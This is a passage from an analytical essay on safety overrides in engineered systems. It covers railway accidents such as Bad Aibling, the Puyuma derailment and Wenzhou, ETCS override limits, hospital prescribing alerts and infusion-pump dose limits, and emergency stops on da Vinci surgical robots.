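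A linked pump still copies mistakes in the order or the patient's recorded weight, and the dose limits catch only mistakes that put the dose outside the usual range. Scanning also depends on a correct label. In the New Zealand case, two nurses made up an infusion from the wrong drug, and they would presumably have labelled it with the name of the drug they thought they were using.

Hospitals still need manual programming when the network fails or a patient needs a drug that is not in the drug library. The Joint Commission advises them to plan for these cases and to have two people check the settings independently. Nurses who seldom program a pump by hand may be less practised when they have to do it.

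Nurses can also use manual programming to bypass the link when it is working. They have reported that scanning probably takes a little longer than typing the settings, so a busy nurse has a reason to skip it. A warning can also give a nurse a reason to bypass the link, as in the Pennsylvania heparin case, where the nurse switched to manual programming after receiving one.

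## Overrides that need a second person or a remote check

The fireman on Tangmere opened the isolating valve himself, and a nurse can bypass a pump's drug library without asking anyone. Organisations can involve someone else in two main ways. They can require a second person's consent before the override, as when a British signaller authorises a driver to pass a red signal. Or they can let the operator act alone and alert someone soon afterwards, for example through an alarm in a control room.

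### Consent before an override and detection after it

Requiring a second person's consent can stop a mistaken override before it does harm, but only if that person knows enough to refuse. Suppose drivers make ten mistaken requests to override a safeguard (the numbers here are invented). A signaller who checks each request against a panel showing every train might refuse eight of them. One who relies on the driver's description might refuse only two, because a driver who has misread the situation will also describe it wrongly. In both cases, the paperwork would show a second person's approval for every override that went ahead.

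Consent also depends on the operator asking for it. At Mannheim, the signaller could have corrected the driver's mistake, but the driver never called.

Detection doesn't delay the operator, which is useful when a fault needs quick action. But the equipment has to send a message, and somebody has to notice it and act before the danger arrives. If the equipment works on 95 percent of trains, staff notice 80 percent of its messages, and they act in time on 90 percent of those, they will correct about 68 percent of mistaken overrides.

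The time available to detect an override varies a great deal. At Wootton Bassett there was little more than a minute, so even alert control room staff might have called too late. A data recorder reveals an override only after the journey, even if its channel for the valve is working.

### Bad Aibling, 2016

Signallers can override safeguards too. Their main safeguard is the interlocking, equipment that keeps a signal red if clearing it would send a train into the path of another. When a fault keeps a signal red, a German signaller can light a substitute signal, a set of white lights that authorises the driver to pass the red one. The signaller must first make sure the line ahead is clear.

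On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor in Bavaria, on a mostly single-track line. The signaller at Bad Aibling had already let the eastbound train onto the single track towards Kolbermoor. When he tried to send the westbound train onto the same track, the interlocking correctly kept that train's signal red. He overrode the red signal by lighting the substitute signal, and the trains collided head-on. Twelve people died and more than 80 were injured.

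The signaller had been playing a game on his phone while on duty. When he realised his mistake, he made an emergency radio call but sent it to the wrong group, and the drivers did not hear it. In December 2016 the regional court in Traunstein convicted him of negligent homicide and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

The westbound driver was the second person, but he had no reason to refuse. The substitute signal permitted him to go, and nothing in his cab showed the other train. Requiring a signaller's consent protects a train from its driver's mistakes but not from the signaller's.

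Equipment that blocked the substitute signal whenever the track ahead appeared occupied would have prevented this collision. But a fault in the train detection equipment can make an empty track appear occupied, and signallers need the substitute signal for faults like that. Instead, a second signaller could approve the signal's use after independently checking where the trains are.

### Denbigh Hall, 2025

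More checking does not help much if the checkers all lack the same knowledge. RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction* (2026) describes an out-of-service passenger train that was leaving Bletchley for a depot in Northampton on 26 June 2025. A fault prevented the driver from moving the train from the cab at one end, so it had to cross a junction against the normal direction of traffic.

Signalling staff at Rugby planned and set a path for the train without realising it was invalid, and they did not find the mistake in their later checks. The signaller authorised the driver to pass a red signal at the start of the movement. At the junction, the train had to cross switch diamonds, which are movable rails where two tracks cross at a shallow angle. The diamonds were in an unsafe position, nobody in the leading cab noticed, and the train derailed at 15 miles an hour. None of the four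 crew members was hurt.

RAIB considered differences in the staff's understanding of switch diamonds a probable factor. It considered it possible that the training for signallers did not include enough of the information and strategies that experienced signallers use. The rule book did not cover this kind of movement. The signaller broke the rules unintentionally by authorising the driver to pass the signal.

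A signaller in this position may have no reason to refuse, because the request is legitimate, the train has to move, and the plan looks sound to everyone who has seen it. RAIB recommended that Network Rail teach signallers ways to set up and check a path, and that both Network Rail and the train operator teach their staff about switch diamonds.

It also reminded drivers that they may approach a junction more slowly than 15 miles an hour during such a movement. Slowing down could make the driver's check more useful, because the driver can see the rails directly and has more time to notice if they are wrong.

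### The 2007 Dali accident and Taiwan's remote monitor

Taiwan's railway tried to detect overrides remotely after an accident near Dali, on the north-east coast, on 15 June 2007. A driver had isolated the automatic train protection (ATP) without good reason. According to the Control Yuan, the government branch that investigates public bodies, five people died and 17 were injured.

The following year, the Taiwan Railways Administration (TRA) decided to monitor its trains' ATP isolation switches. When a driver turned the switch, the train's radio would send the train's number and ATP status to the central dispatch office. The Yilan District Prosecutors Office's *The Investigation of TRA Puyuma Derailment Case Has Been Concluded* (2019) says the monitor cost 18 million Taiwan dollars and entered service in May 2010.

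The monitor gave dispatchers a chance to respond when a driver isolated ATP, but it could not prevent the isolation. According to a Control Yuan censure of the railway, the rules as amended in November 2018 require dispatchers to remind the driver to restart the equipment. If that fails, they must arrange for another train or a second person in the cab, and have stations along the line call the driver by radio.

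Drivers also had to report the isolation themselves. The Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院民事判決*, a civil judgment from August 2025, describes the rules that applied to the driver in the 2018 accident. He was not allowed to switch off a working ATP system at will. If he switched it off while the train was running, he had to tell the train dispatcher and ask to turn it back on at the next station.

### The Puyuma express, 2018

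TRA's Puyuma trains tilt on curves, which lets them run faster but uses compressed air. On 21 October 2018, a Puyuma express left Shulin, near Taipei, for Taitung at 14:49 with two of its four air compressors shut down. On the winding coastal line, the tilting used air faster than the other two could supply it. Whenever the pressure fell too low, the train's control system cut the power, and sometimes the parking brake also came on.

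The power first failed at 15:39. At 16:05 the driver reported the problem to a station master, who passed it on. The train dispatcher replied that the driver should keep going as far as he could. Another dispatcher, who handled mechanical faults, then asked the driver whether he meant the air conditioning. The driver said yes, although he had been talking about the air compressors.

At 16:14 the train stopped about 1.8 kilometres before Daxi station. Low air pressure showed only on a gauge, and the cab display gave no warning of it. The driver suspected ATP was cutting the power. He isolated ATP at 16:17:55, and the train moved off ten seconds later. At 16:18:27, low air pressure cut the power again.

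The driver therefore had good evidence within 32 seconds that ATP was not the cause. He still left it off at Toucheng, the next station where the rules required him to switch it back on, and during the stops at Yilan and Luodong.

At 16:25 the driver asked the station master at Toucheng to get permission for an unscheduled stop. The radio reception was poor, and the station master asked whether a passenger had boarded the wrong train. The driver again said yes. The train dispatcher refused the stop, partly because the train was already late.

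Two inspectors boarded at Yilan to look for a fault in the air conditioning and power supply, but found nothing. Dispatchers then agreed to replace the train at Hualien, further down the line, and one of them said they would have to pray that it got there.

The train left Luodong at 16:44:51. The driver set the speed control to 140 kilometres an hour, although the limit was 130, and kept discussing a compressor circuit breaker over the radio. The Taiwan High Court judgment records 237 radio transmissions in less than 48 minutes, or about one every 12 seconds.

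The train derailed near Xinma station at 16:49:27, travelling at about 141 kilometres an hour on a curve with a limit of 75. Eighteen people died. Estimates of the number injured vary, but the Control Yuan's revised figure is 279.

The sideways acceleration on a curve is the square of the speed divided by the radius. This curve had a radius of 306 metres, so the train experienced about 5 metres per second squared, compared with 1.4 at the speed limit. Experts from Feng Chia University calculated that the train would overturn at about 130 kilometres an hour.

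### What the driver told the dispatchers

Official accounts conflict on whether the driver reported switching ATP off. TRA claimed that he had not told the dispatch office (Taipei Times, 2018). On the same day, a government task force contradicted the railway, saying he had told dispatchers at 16:46 (Ku and Lee, 2018, *Puyuma driver did notify about turning off ATP*).

A government report the following month also concluded that he had told a dispatcher. According to Associated Press' *Driver manually controlled train speed in Taiwan derailment* (2018), the dispatcher questioned whether switching ATP off was a good idea, and the train derailed less than two minutes later. But in June 2019 the Yilan District Prosecutors Office said the driver had not reported switching ATP off and the dispatchers had not known. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the driver maintained he had informed the railway.

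Most of these accounts are consistent if the driver said nothing when he isolated ATP and mentioned it about half an hour later. The Control Yuan's timeline includes a call with the mechanical dispatcher from 16:46:57 to 16:48:32. That call matches the task force's time, the later report of a conversation less than two minutes before the derailment, and the claim by passengers' representatives in the High Court case that he told the mechanical dispatcher at about 16:48. The prosecutors' account is harder to reconcile, unless the dispatcher did not take in what the driver said.

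A report at 16:48 would have left almost a minute and a half before the derailment. If the train could brake at 0.7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 seconds and 790 metres to slow from 141 to 75 kilometres an hour. An immediate instruction to slow down could therefore have prevented the derailment. But the mechanical dispatcher was trying to fix the compressors, and a different dispatcher was responsible for the precautions that should follow an ATP isolation.

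### Why the dispatchers could not help

The driver had also made the fault harder to diagnose by isolating ATP. The isolation produced its own fault messages, which he reported as symptoms of the original problem to dispatchers and inspectors who were trying to judge the state of the train from his description.

Taiwan's transport safety board published its final report in October 2020 and identified 50 factors in the derailment. The board found that ATP had been working properly before the driver switched it off, according to the Taipei Times. In its manual, the manufacturer told drivers to stop at once and wait for instructions if the air pressure fell below 6.5 bar, but TRA had not given the drivers this material. TRA also had no clear list of the equipment that had to work before a train could leave.

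The railway's rules on who could decide what were also confusing. The driver believed that the dispatcher had refused to let him stop, but the Control Yuan was told that drivers could decide for themselves whether to stop for a fault and that dispatchers had no power to refuse. The driver asked for permission to stop the train, which was safe, but did something dangerous without asking. A second person's consent is most useful when an operator wants to leave a safe state or remove a protection.

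After he isolated ATP, very little restrained the driver. The safety board found that TRA told drivers to pay attention but listed no specific actions. The rules kept the same maximum speed of 130 kilometres an hour for tilting trains on this line, whether or not ATP was working. If the equipment had enforced a maximum of, say, 80 whenever ATP was off, the train would have entered the curve slightly above the curve's limit but far below the speed at which it would overturn.

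### The monitor that was never connected

The remote monitor should have alerted dispatchers to the isolation at 16:17:55, more than 31 minutes before the derailment. They received no alarm, because the wire between the isolation switch and the radio had never been connected on the Puyuma trains.

TRA's specification for the trains included the monitor, but the manufacturer, Nippon Sharyo, delivered them without the connection. It later suggested that its designers had not checked thoroughly enough. TRA's acceptance tests covered the radio but not the message it was supposed to send when a driver isolated ATP, and the fault lasted for six years.

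The prosecutors counted some six hundred reports between 2014 and 2018 in which drivers said the monitor was not working, and accused the head of the dispatch office of failing to act on them. But the Control Yuan found that maintenance staff had not discovered the missing connection. Both could be true if the reports reached the dispatch office but nobody passed them on to maintenance.

The monitor sent a message when a driver isolated ATP, so dispatchers couldn't tell a train with a missing wire from one with working ATP. If each train had instead sent a regular message confirming that ATP was on, the Puyuma trains would have stood out on their first day in service. The AWS magnets on British tracks work on the same principle.

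With half an hour and two station stops, dispatchers would have had plenty of time to act on an alarm, but they might have ignored it. The monitor had sent so many unnecessary alarms from other trains that dispatchers no longer trusted it. The Control Yuan doubted that the monitor would be effective even after the repair, which TRA completed on all 18 Puyuma trains within about a month, according to Taipei Times.

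### The court cases

Prosecutors charged the driver, the head of the dispatch office and the official responsible for the acceptance tests with causing death by negligence. In October 2021 the Yilan District Court sentenced the driver to four years and six months in prison and acquitted the two officials (Lin and Madjar, *Puyuma Express driver ruled responsible*, 2021). The officials' lawyers had argued that their clients' work had no causal link to the deaths. The Supreme Court upheld the driver's sentence in March 2023 (Focus Taiwan, *Supreme Court upholds 4.5-year sentence in Puyuma derailment case*, 2023).

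TRA also sued Sumitomo, the Japanese company that had supplied the trains, for 610 million Taiwan dollars over the missing connection and the design of the air compressors. Taipei Times (2021) reported that the Taipei District Court rejected the claim.

The civil courts spread responsibility more widely than the criminal courts. In the 2025 judgment, the High Court held both the driver and TRA liable to injured and bereaved passengers. It found that TRA had not taken enough care in choosing and supervising the driver, and it criticised the confused lines of command in the control room. Taipei Times (2024) reported that, in another case, the High Court ordered the driver to pay 2.93 million Taiwan dollars, half the compensation TRA owed one claimant.

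### Another undetected isolation in 2019

On 6 August 2019, less than ten months after the derailment, another TRA driver isolated ATP without the dispatchers noticing, even though the monitor was connected. After the local train ran past a scheduled stop in Kaohsiung, the driver cancelled its radio registration, isolated ATP and reversed to the station without telling the dispatchers. The monitor sent its alarms through the same radio system, so the isolation did not appear on their screens.

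An express had meanwhile entered the same section of track. A screen in the control room had also failed, and the dispatchers were too busy trying to fix it to realise that a train was reversing. According to a fuller Control Yuan report, the express driver's alertness prevented a collision.

The local depot's first report mentioned the missed stop but not the isolation or the reversing. TRA's headquarters learned of the incident from a tip-off letter in September. So the people responsible for detecting an override may have reasons to keep quiet about it, like drivers who do not report an automatic stop.

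A remote check is much more reliable if the operator cannot switch off the channel it uses. Where that is impractical, the control room can treat it as an alarm when a moving train disappears from the radio system. TRA said it also planned a backup system to limit a train's speed, which could help even if no dispatcher noticed the isolation.

### The override function in ETCS

The European Train Control System (ETCS) lets drivers override a stop but limits how far and how fast they can go. It gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to run to a certain point. If the train passes that point, ETCS applies the emergency brakes. When a signal or other equipment has failed, the signaller may need to send the train past that point anyway. European operating rules require the driver to get the signaller's formal instruction before using the override.

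The ETCS System Requirements Specification (SUBSET-026) allows the driver to select the override only in certain operating modes and at or below a set speed. By default that speed is zero, so the train must be stationary. While the override is active, ETCS does not brake the train for passing the end of its authority, but it limits the train to 30 kilometres an hour by default.

By default, the override ends after 60 seconds or 200 metres, whichever comes first. It ends sooner if the train passes the point where its old authority ended or receives a new authority. At a steady 30 kilometres an hour, a train covers 200 metres in 24 seconds, so it usually reaches the distance limit first. The time limit applies mainly when a driver selects the override and then waits. Each country can set its own limits.

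When the override ends, the train normally continues in a mode called "staff responsible". The driver must make sure the line is clear, while ETCS enforces a speed limit, 40 kilometres an hour by default. Transmitters in the track can still make the train stop. Full supervision resumes when the train receives a new movement authority, which specifies how far it may go.

The driver therefore doesn't have to remember to switch the protection back on, as the Puyuma driver should have done at three stations. The low speed also reduces the harm if the signaller was wrong to give permission. But a slow train can still derail if the signaller sends it along an invalid path. The Denbigh Hall train derailed at 24 kilometres an hour, below both ETCS speed limits.

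ETCS cannot check whether the signaller gave permission. It also has a separate isolation switch for faults in its own equipment. A driver who wrongly blamed ETCS for a loss of power, as the Puyuma driver blamed ATP, could use that switch and remove all these limits.

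## When the operator cannot override

An override such as the one in ETCS can itself fail, and some safeguards have no override. The operator must then wait for somebody else to correct the safeguard's mistake. On a railway the wait usually causes only a delay, but near Wenzhou in eastern China it left a train standing where the signalling equipment could not detect it.

### Wenzhou, 2011

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. China's State Administration of Work Safety published its report that December. Railway Gazette summarised the findings, and Li, Tang and colleagues used the report to analyse the accident in more detail in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*.

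Severe lightning struck the area between 19:27 and 19:34. A fuse failed in the signalling equipment, which could then no longer detect trains on one section of track. A station technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth, which was showing a false green.

Both trains were late. D3115 reached Yongjia station at 19:51 and D301 at 20:12. The control equipment showed a red light for the track ahead, which could mean that a train was there or that the detection circuit had failed. The dispatcher told D3115's driver to go on, and to switch to on-sight mode below 20 kilometres an hour if he met red signals. In that mode, automatic train protection (ATP) lets a train enter a section that may be occupied, and the driver has to watch for obstacles.

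At about 20:21, ATP stopped D3115 in the faulty section. The driver tried to override it, as the dispatcher had told him to, but could not get the train moving again for nearly eight minutes. Neither Railway Gazette nor Li and colleagues say how many times he tried. While the train was stopped, he called the dispatcher six times and a station operator called him three times, but none of the calls connected.

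The dispatcher's display showed the section as clear, so he sent D301 out of Yongjia as normal. At about 20:29 D3115 finally moved off, and it reappeared on the display when it entered the next section, where the detection circuit worked. The dispatchers tried to warn D301's driver by radio, but less than a minute later, at 20:30:05, D301 hit D3115 at 99 kilometres an hour.

### How much the failed restart contributed

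The signalling fault was the main cause. It stopped D3115 needlessly and then failed to stop D301. If train detection had worked, the signals would have held D301 back however long D3115 stood on the viaduct.

But the failed restart probably made the collision much more likely, because it kept D3115 in the section where the equipment could not detect it. When the train did move, it reached the next section within about a minute. At 20 kilometres an hour a train covers 333 metres in a minute, so D3115 had been standing a few hundred metres from track where the equipment would have detected it.

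If the first attempt had worked, D3115 would probably have reappeared on the display before D301 left Yongjia. Even a restart three minutes earlier than the actual one might have been enough. A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 80 seconds to stop from 200 kilometres an hour, so D301 could have stopped in time if the dispatchers had reached its driver promptly. But they might not have, because the radio had already failed nine times that evening, and a dispatcher who knew about false red lights could have mistaken D3115's reappearance for another false light.

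The dispatcher could also have prevented the collision without any restart by holding D301 at Yongjia until he knew where D3115 was. Li and colleagues list several reasons why he did not. He worked a 12-hour shift, handled eight other trains in the seven minutes before he sent D301 out, and believed the equipment would fail safely. He had also asked about the state of the line through a train coming the other way.

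The official investigation held 54 people responsible and mainly blamed design and management. According to Han (2012), it found that the designers of the control equipment had no formal development team and never assessed the system comprehensively, and that the railway ministry allowed the equipment into service without enough testing. Dong (2012) re-analysed the accident in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, which also blamed poor safety management throughout the railway and recommended a professional train safety authority at the highest level.

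Wenzhou is a good reason to make sure the restart function works, but it only weakly supports making restarts easy in general. At Mannheim, the driver restarted within half a minute, which caused the collision. A low speed limit helps with both problems. It lets a train leave a faulty section, and at 20 kilometres an hour the train can stop in about 22 metres at the same braking rate, so the driver can usually stop short of anything in sight.

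### A prescribing alert that was almost impossible to pass

The evidence on this question is better for hospitals, because researchers in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard limit in a randomised trial. Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing both.

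*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006 at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to two groups. One group continued to receive phone calls from pharmacists. For the other, the prescribing software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

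Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis carinii* pneumonia.

The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs. The software blocked 194 orders in the alert group and recorded 148 in the phone-call group that it would have blocked. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2 percent of the alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent of the recorded orders in the phone-call group (20 of 148). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88 percent lower with the alert.

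This is strong evidence that the alert changed what clinicians did in the first ten minutes. But the comparison may overstate its effect, because a pharmacist's call could come after those ten minutes. The alert worked best in its first three months and then steadily lost some of its effect, although the two groups still differed at the end.

### The delays that ended the trial

The researchers checked monthly for harmful side effects of the alert and found four patients whose treatment it had disrupted. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin late, one by one day and the other by three days.

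The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical.

Brian Strom, who led the trial, said the alert "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people" (Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*). His claim that it hurt people goes further than the patients' records support, since the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts in this group involved only 52 patients, and about one in 13 of them had their treatment disrupted. At that rate, wider use would probably have injured someone eventually.

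The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not measure how much bleeding it prevented. If clinicians in the alert group had held back as rarely as those in the phone-call group, they would have done so after about 26 of the 194 alerts instead of 111. That difference of 85 can't be compared directly with the four disrupted treatments, because there were almost four alerts per patient. The 85 may represent only about 23 patients, many of whom might never have bled.

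A call to the pharmacy takes minutes, yet three of the patients waited between one and three days. Some clinicians may have forgotten about the blocked order or assumed that someone else would handle it. If so, having a pharmacist check a list of blocked orders every few hours would have helped more than a faster way past the alert.

Delays like these seem to be uncommon with prescribing alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. It singled out two exceptions, the warfarin trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Most of the alerts interrupted clinicians, which is milder than blocking the order.

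### Hard limits on infusion pumps

The evidence on harm from pump limits is much thinner. Hard limits block thousands of doses a year, but published cases in which one was shown to have delayed an urgent infusion are hard to find. Such delays may be rare, since a nurse can often program a slightly lower dose at once and call a doctor, or they may go unrecorded, since pump logs don't include the patient's condition.

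There is better evidence that an unsuitable drug library pushes staff into a less safe route, and overly strict limits are not the only cause. In the Cincinnati neonatal unit, Melton and colleagues asked nurses about the 11 to 16 percent of infusions that ran without dose checking, and learned that the library lacked many of the fluids the unit used. The library did not forbid those fluids, but nurses could give them only without dose checking, so the gaps had much the same effect as a limit that is too strict.

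A hard limit may be worse than a soft one if nurses can bypass it by programming the pump outside the library. Overriding a soft limit leaves the dose check running for later changes, but programming outside the library turns the check off for the rest of the infusion.

### When a soft limit is better than a hard one

The choice between a soft and a hard limit depends on five quantities. Let v be the share of warnings that are correct (the positive predictive value). Let a be the share of correct warnings that operators override when the limit is soft, and b the share of false warnings they override. Let H be the harm of an override that lets a dangerous action through, and D the harm of a block that stops a safe and needed action.

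A hard limit blocks every action that triggers it, so it does harm only when the warning is false. Its average harm per warning is

hard = (1 − v)·D

A soft limit does harm when operators override a correct warning or obey a false one:

soft = v·a·H + (1 − v)·(1 − b)·D

The soft limit is better when the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting (1 − v)·(1 − b)·D from both leaves

(1 − v)·b·D > v·a·H

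The left side is the harm operators avoid by overriding false warnings, and the right side is the harm they cause by overriding correct ones.

Suppose a pump gives 100 warnings about a drug that keeps up blood pressure, and only ten are correct (all the numbers are invented). When nurses can override the warnings, they override three of the ten correct ones and 81 of the 90 false ones. A wrong override does 20 units of harm. A wrong block does 5, because the patient may deteriorate without the drug. A hard limit, which nurses cannot override, would produce 90 wrong blocks, or 450 units of harm. A soft limit, which they can override, would produce three wrong overrides and nine wrong blocks, or only 105 units.

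Now suppose the drug can safely wait while the nurse checks with a doctor, so a wrong block causes only 0.5 units of harm, and everything else stays the same. The hard limit then causes 45 units of harm and the soft limit 64.5, so the hard limit is better even though nine out of ten of its warnings are false.

Nurses override 84 percent of the warnings in both examples, so a high override rate alone doesn't show whether a limit should be soft or hard. The choice depends on how much more often people override false warnings than correct ones. If they can't tell the two apart, a equals b, both cancel out, and the soft limit is better only when (1 − v)·D exceeds v·H. With v at about 11 percent, as in the hard stops that Sutherland and colleagues studied, a soft limit would then be better if a wrong block did more than about an eighth as much harm as a wrong override. Most of those hard stops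 blocked doses only slightly over the limit, which probably does much less harm than that.

Hospitals seldom have good figures for a, b or D, so the inequality helps more with finding the question that decides a case than with calculating an answer. Vasopressors, the blood-pressure drugs for which five hospitals added hard limits, are a difficult case because both H and D are large. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use hard alerts extremely judiciously, and gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. That case is easier because the warning is almost certainly correct and the patient loses little by waiting.

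Hospitals can also use both kinds of limit for the same drug. A soft limit makes sense just above the usual range, where many warnings are false, and a hard limit makes sense far above it, where nearly every entry is a mistake. The pumps described in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* work this way, with hard limits for doses that would be toxic or likely to cause harm.

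Another option is to make the warnings more accurate. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a paper by an expert panel, notes that hospitals often set broad limits to accommodate unusual patients, which can allow overdoses in everyone else. It suggests keeping the limits narrow for most patients and widening them only for groups that often need unusual doses. This would reduce wrong blocks and missed overdoses, provided the hospital put each patient in the right group.

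### Do emergency overrides become routine?

The argument for always having an emergency override is that designers cannot foresee every situation. A patient may need an unexpected dose, or a train may have to leave a place that has become dangerous. The Philadelphia alert prohibited a drug combination that is usually a mistake, but it also disrupted necessary treatment for four patients in six months.

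The usual objection is that an override for emergencies soon becomes an override for convenience, as the isolating valve on the locomotive Tangmere did. In the inequality, a would then rise over time. For the drug that can wait, the soft limit is better only while nurses override fewer than about 20 percent of the correct warnings. In a unit where that share drifts from 10 percent to 30, the soft limit would be the better choice at first but not later. For the blood-pressure drug, the soft limit would remain better even if nurses overrode every correct warning, so routine use is a much weaker objection there.

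The Philadelphia trial provides some evidence for both sides. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts in six months, so an override for one narrow, stated reason did not become routine in that time. But the alert became somewhat less effective overall after three months, possibly because clinicians were getting used to working around it.

Emergency overrides plausibly save lives, but the effect is poorly measured because investigators seldom see an override that prevented an accident. Counting every uneventful override as justified would overstate their benefit, since most unnecessary overrides are uneventful too.

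It is usually better to keep the emergency override and make it harder to use out of habit than to remove it. An override can cover one action, expire automatically and require the operator to give a reason that somebody later reads. These conditions must be quick enough to meet in an emergency. Staff also have to practise using the override, and engineers have to test it while the surrounding equipment is faulty. The driver of train D3115 had permission to override ATP, and a speed limit made doing so fairly safe, but the override did not work for almost eight minutes.

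## Stopping a surgical robot and taking over by hand

A surgical robot, like the train near Wenzhou, can stop where it is dangerous to stay still. Its instruments may be holding tissue deep inside the patient. Someone then has to clear the fault, or remove the instruments so that the team can finish by hand.

### Faults, restarts and the emergency stop

The US company Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot. According to a draft manual for one model, the da Vinci Si (Intuitive Surgical, 2014), when the robot detects a fault, all its arms lock, an alarm beeps and a message describes the error. The software classes the fault as recoverable or non-recoverable.

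Staff can override a recoverable fault by touching "Recover" on a screen, and the robot works again after two seconds. The robot's fault detection stays on, so the arms lock again at once if the fault is still there. That makes the button much safer than isolation. But the manual warns staff not to use the button unless they thoroughly understand the fault's cause, because the arms could move uncontrollably by up to 2 centimetres and the surgeon's hand controls by up to 5 centimetres.

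Two seconds is too short to work out what went wrong, but the patient could lose blood during a hold as long as the one on British trains. The da Vinci therefore depends on the team's judgement, as the Therac-25 did, though the da Vinci's message at least describes the error.

If the fault affects one arm, the team can disable that arm and continue with the others. Intuitive Surgical gave this option in a 2015 safety notice about faulty position sensors. Each joint in the arm has a secondary sensor that checks the primary one, and a batch of the secondary sensors was failing early. A failed secondary sensor could therefore stop the robot even if the arm was moving correctly. If the fault persisted, Intuitive told teams to disable the arm and then continue with three arms, convert to another surgical technique, or abandon the operation.

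After a non-recoverable fault, the team has to remove every instrument and then restart the whole robot. The camera can stay in the patient, but the surgeon loses the picture during the restart.

Staff can also stop the robot themselves with a red emergency stop button on the surgeon's console. The instruments stay where they are, and "Recover" cancels the stop. Another button, on the back of the cart that carries the arms, cuts all power to the cart, so a restart is needed.

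### Why a locked robot can still harm the patient

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) uses "safe state" to mean that the arms are locked and the instruments are not moving. But the patient may still be in danger from whatever the instruments were doing when they stopped.

If an instrument's jaws are closed when someone presses the emergency stop, they stay closed, but their grip may weaken. Pulling the instrument out with its jaws closed can tear tissue, and a weakened grip can release a vessel the jaws were holding shut. The surgeon also cannot use the locked robot to close a vessel that is already bleeding. To take invented figures, a patient losing 200 millilitres of blood a minute would lose a litre, or about a fifth of an adult's blood, if the robot were out of action for five minutes.

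The team can open the instrument's jaws by hand. Someone presses the emergency stop, and the assistant beside the patient inserts a small tool into a socket on the instrument and rotates it about a quarter turn. Most instruments open counter-clockwise, but a few open clockwise. Turning the tool too far or the wrong way can move the instrument unexpectedly. The assistant has to watch the jaws while freeing the tissue, which would be much harder without the camera picture.

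Intuitive Surgical says that to convert to open surgery, the team removes the instruments and camera, disconnects the arms from the tubes that lead into the patient's body, and moves the arms away. Staff can push the arms aside even if the robot has lost all power.

### The grasper that would not let go

In January 2013, a robotic grasper would not release tissue during colorectal surgery. The hospital reported to the FDA that staff had needed "a total system shutdown to get the grasper to open its jaws". Tanner (2013) quoted the report in an Associated Press story, *Robot hot among surgeons but US taking fresh look*, and said that the patient was not injured.

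The story does not mention whether the team tried to open the jaws with a release tool. The shutdown worked, but it also stopped every other instrument. If one of those had been holding a vessel shut, the patient could have started bleeding.

In May 2014 Intuitive revised the manuals and release kits for three da Vinci models and withdrew an emergency grip release wrench, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1964-2014* (2014). The recall summary does not link these changes to the grasper case.

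Tanner also described a hysterectomy in which a robotic arm hit the patient in the face. The surgeon switched from the robot to open surgery. The manufacturer said it did not know whether the patient was hurt.

### Fourteen years of reports to the FDA

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) examined reports in the FDA's device database from 2000 to 2013 to find out how often such events led teams to stop or convert. They searched more than 2.9 million records for the names of robots and their manufacturers, and had 10,624 events after removing duplicates. Manufacturers and distributors had submitted about 98 percent of the reports on these events.

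The researchers wrote software that sorted the free-text descriptions using lists of medical terms, instruments and malfunctions, and then checked its results by hand. A report could belong to several categories. These were the five main types of malfunction:

| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports | Share of these that led to conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 2.4% |
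| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 61.6% |
| Video problems | 275 | 2.6% | 52.7% |

The 1,078 reports about unintended operation are 10.1 percent of the total, not the 8.6 percent stated in the study's abstract and repeated in a 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. The 8.6 percent matches the share of those 1,078 reports in which the team converted. The category is also broader than unintended movement, since it includes instruments that the robot did not recognise or that would not open or close.

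System errors are the robot's own safety stops. They made up 5 percent of the reports but were involved in 330 of the 780 conversions, or 42 percent. Staff probably report a stop less often if they clear it within seconds, so the true share of safety stops that end in conversion is likely well below the 61.6 percent found in the reports. It is unclear from the reports how many of the stops were necessary.

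Teams interrupted the operation in 1,104 of the events (10.4 percent). They restarted the robot in 3.1 percent of all events, converted in 7.3 percent and rescheduled the operation in 2.5 percent. The last three figures add up to more than 10.4 percent because some teams did more than one of these, such as restarting the robot and then converting.

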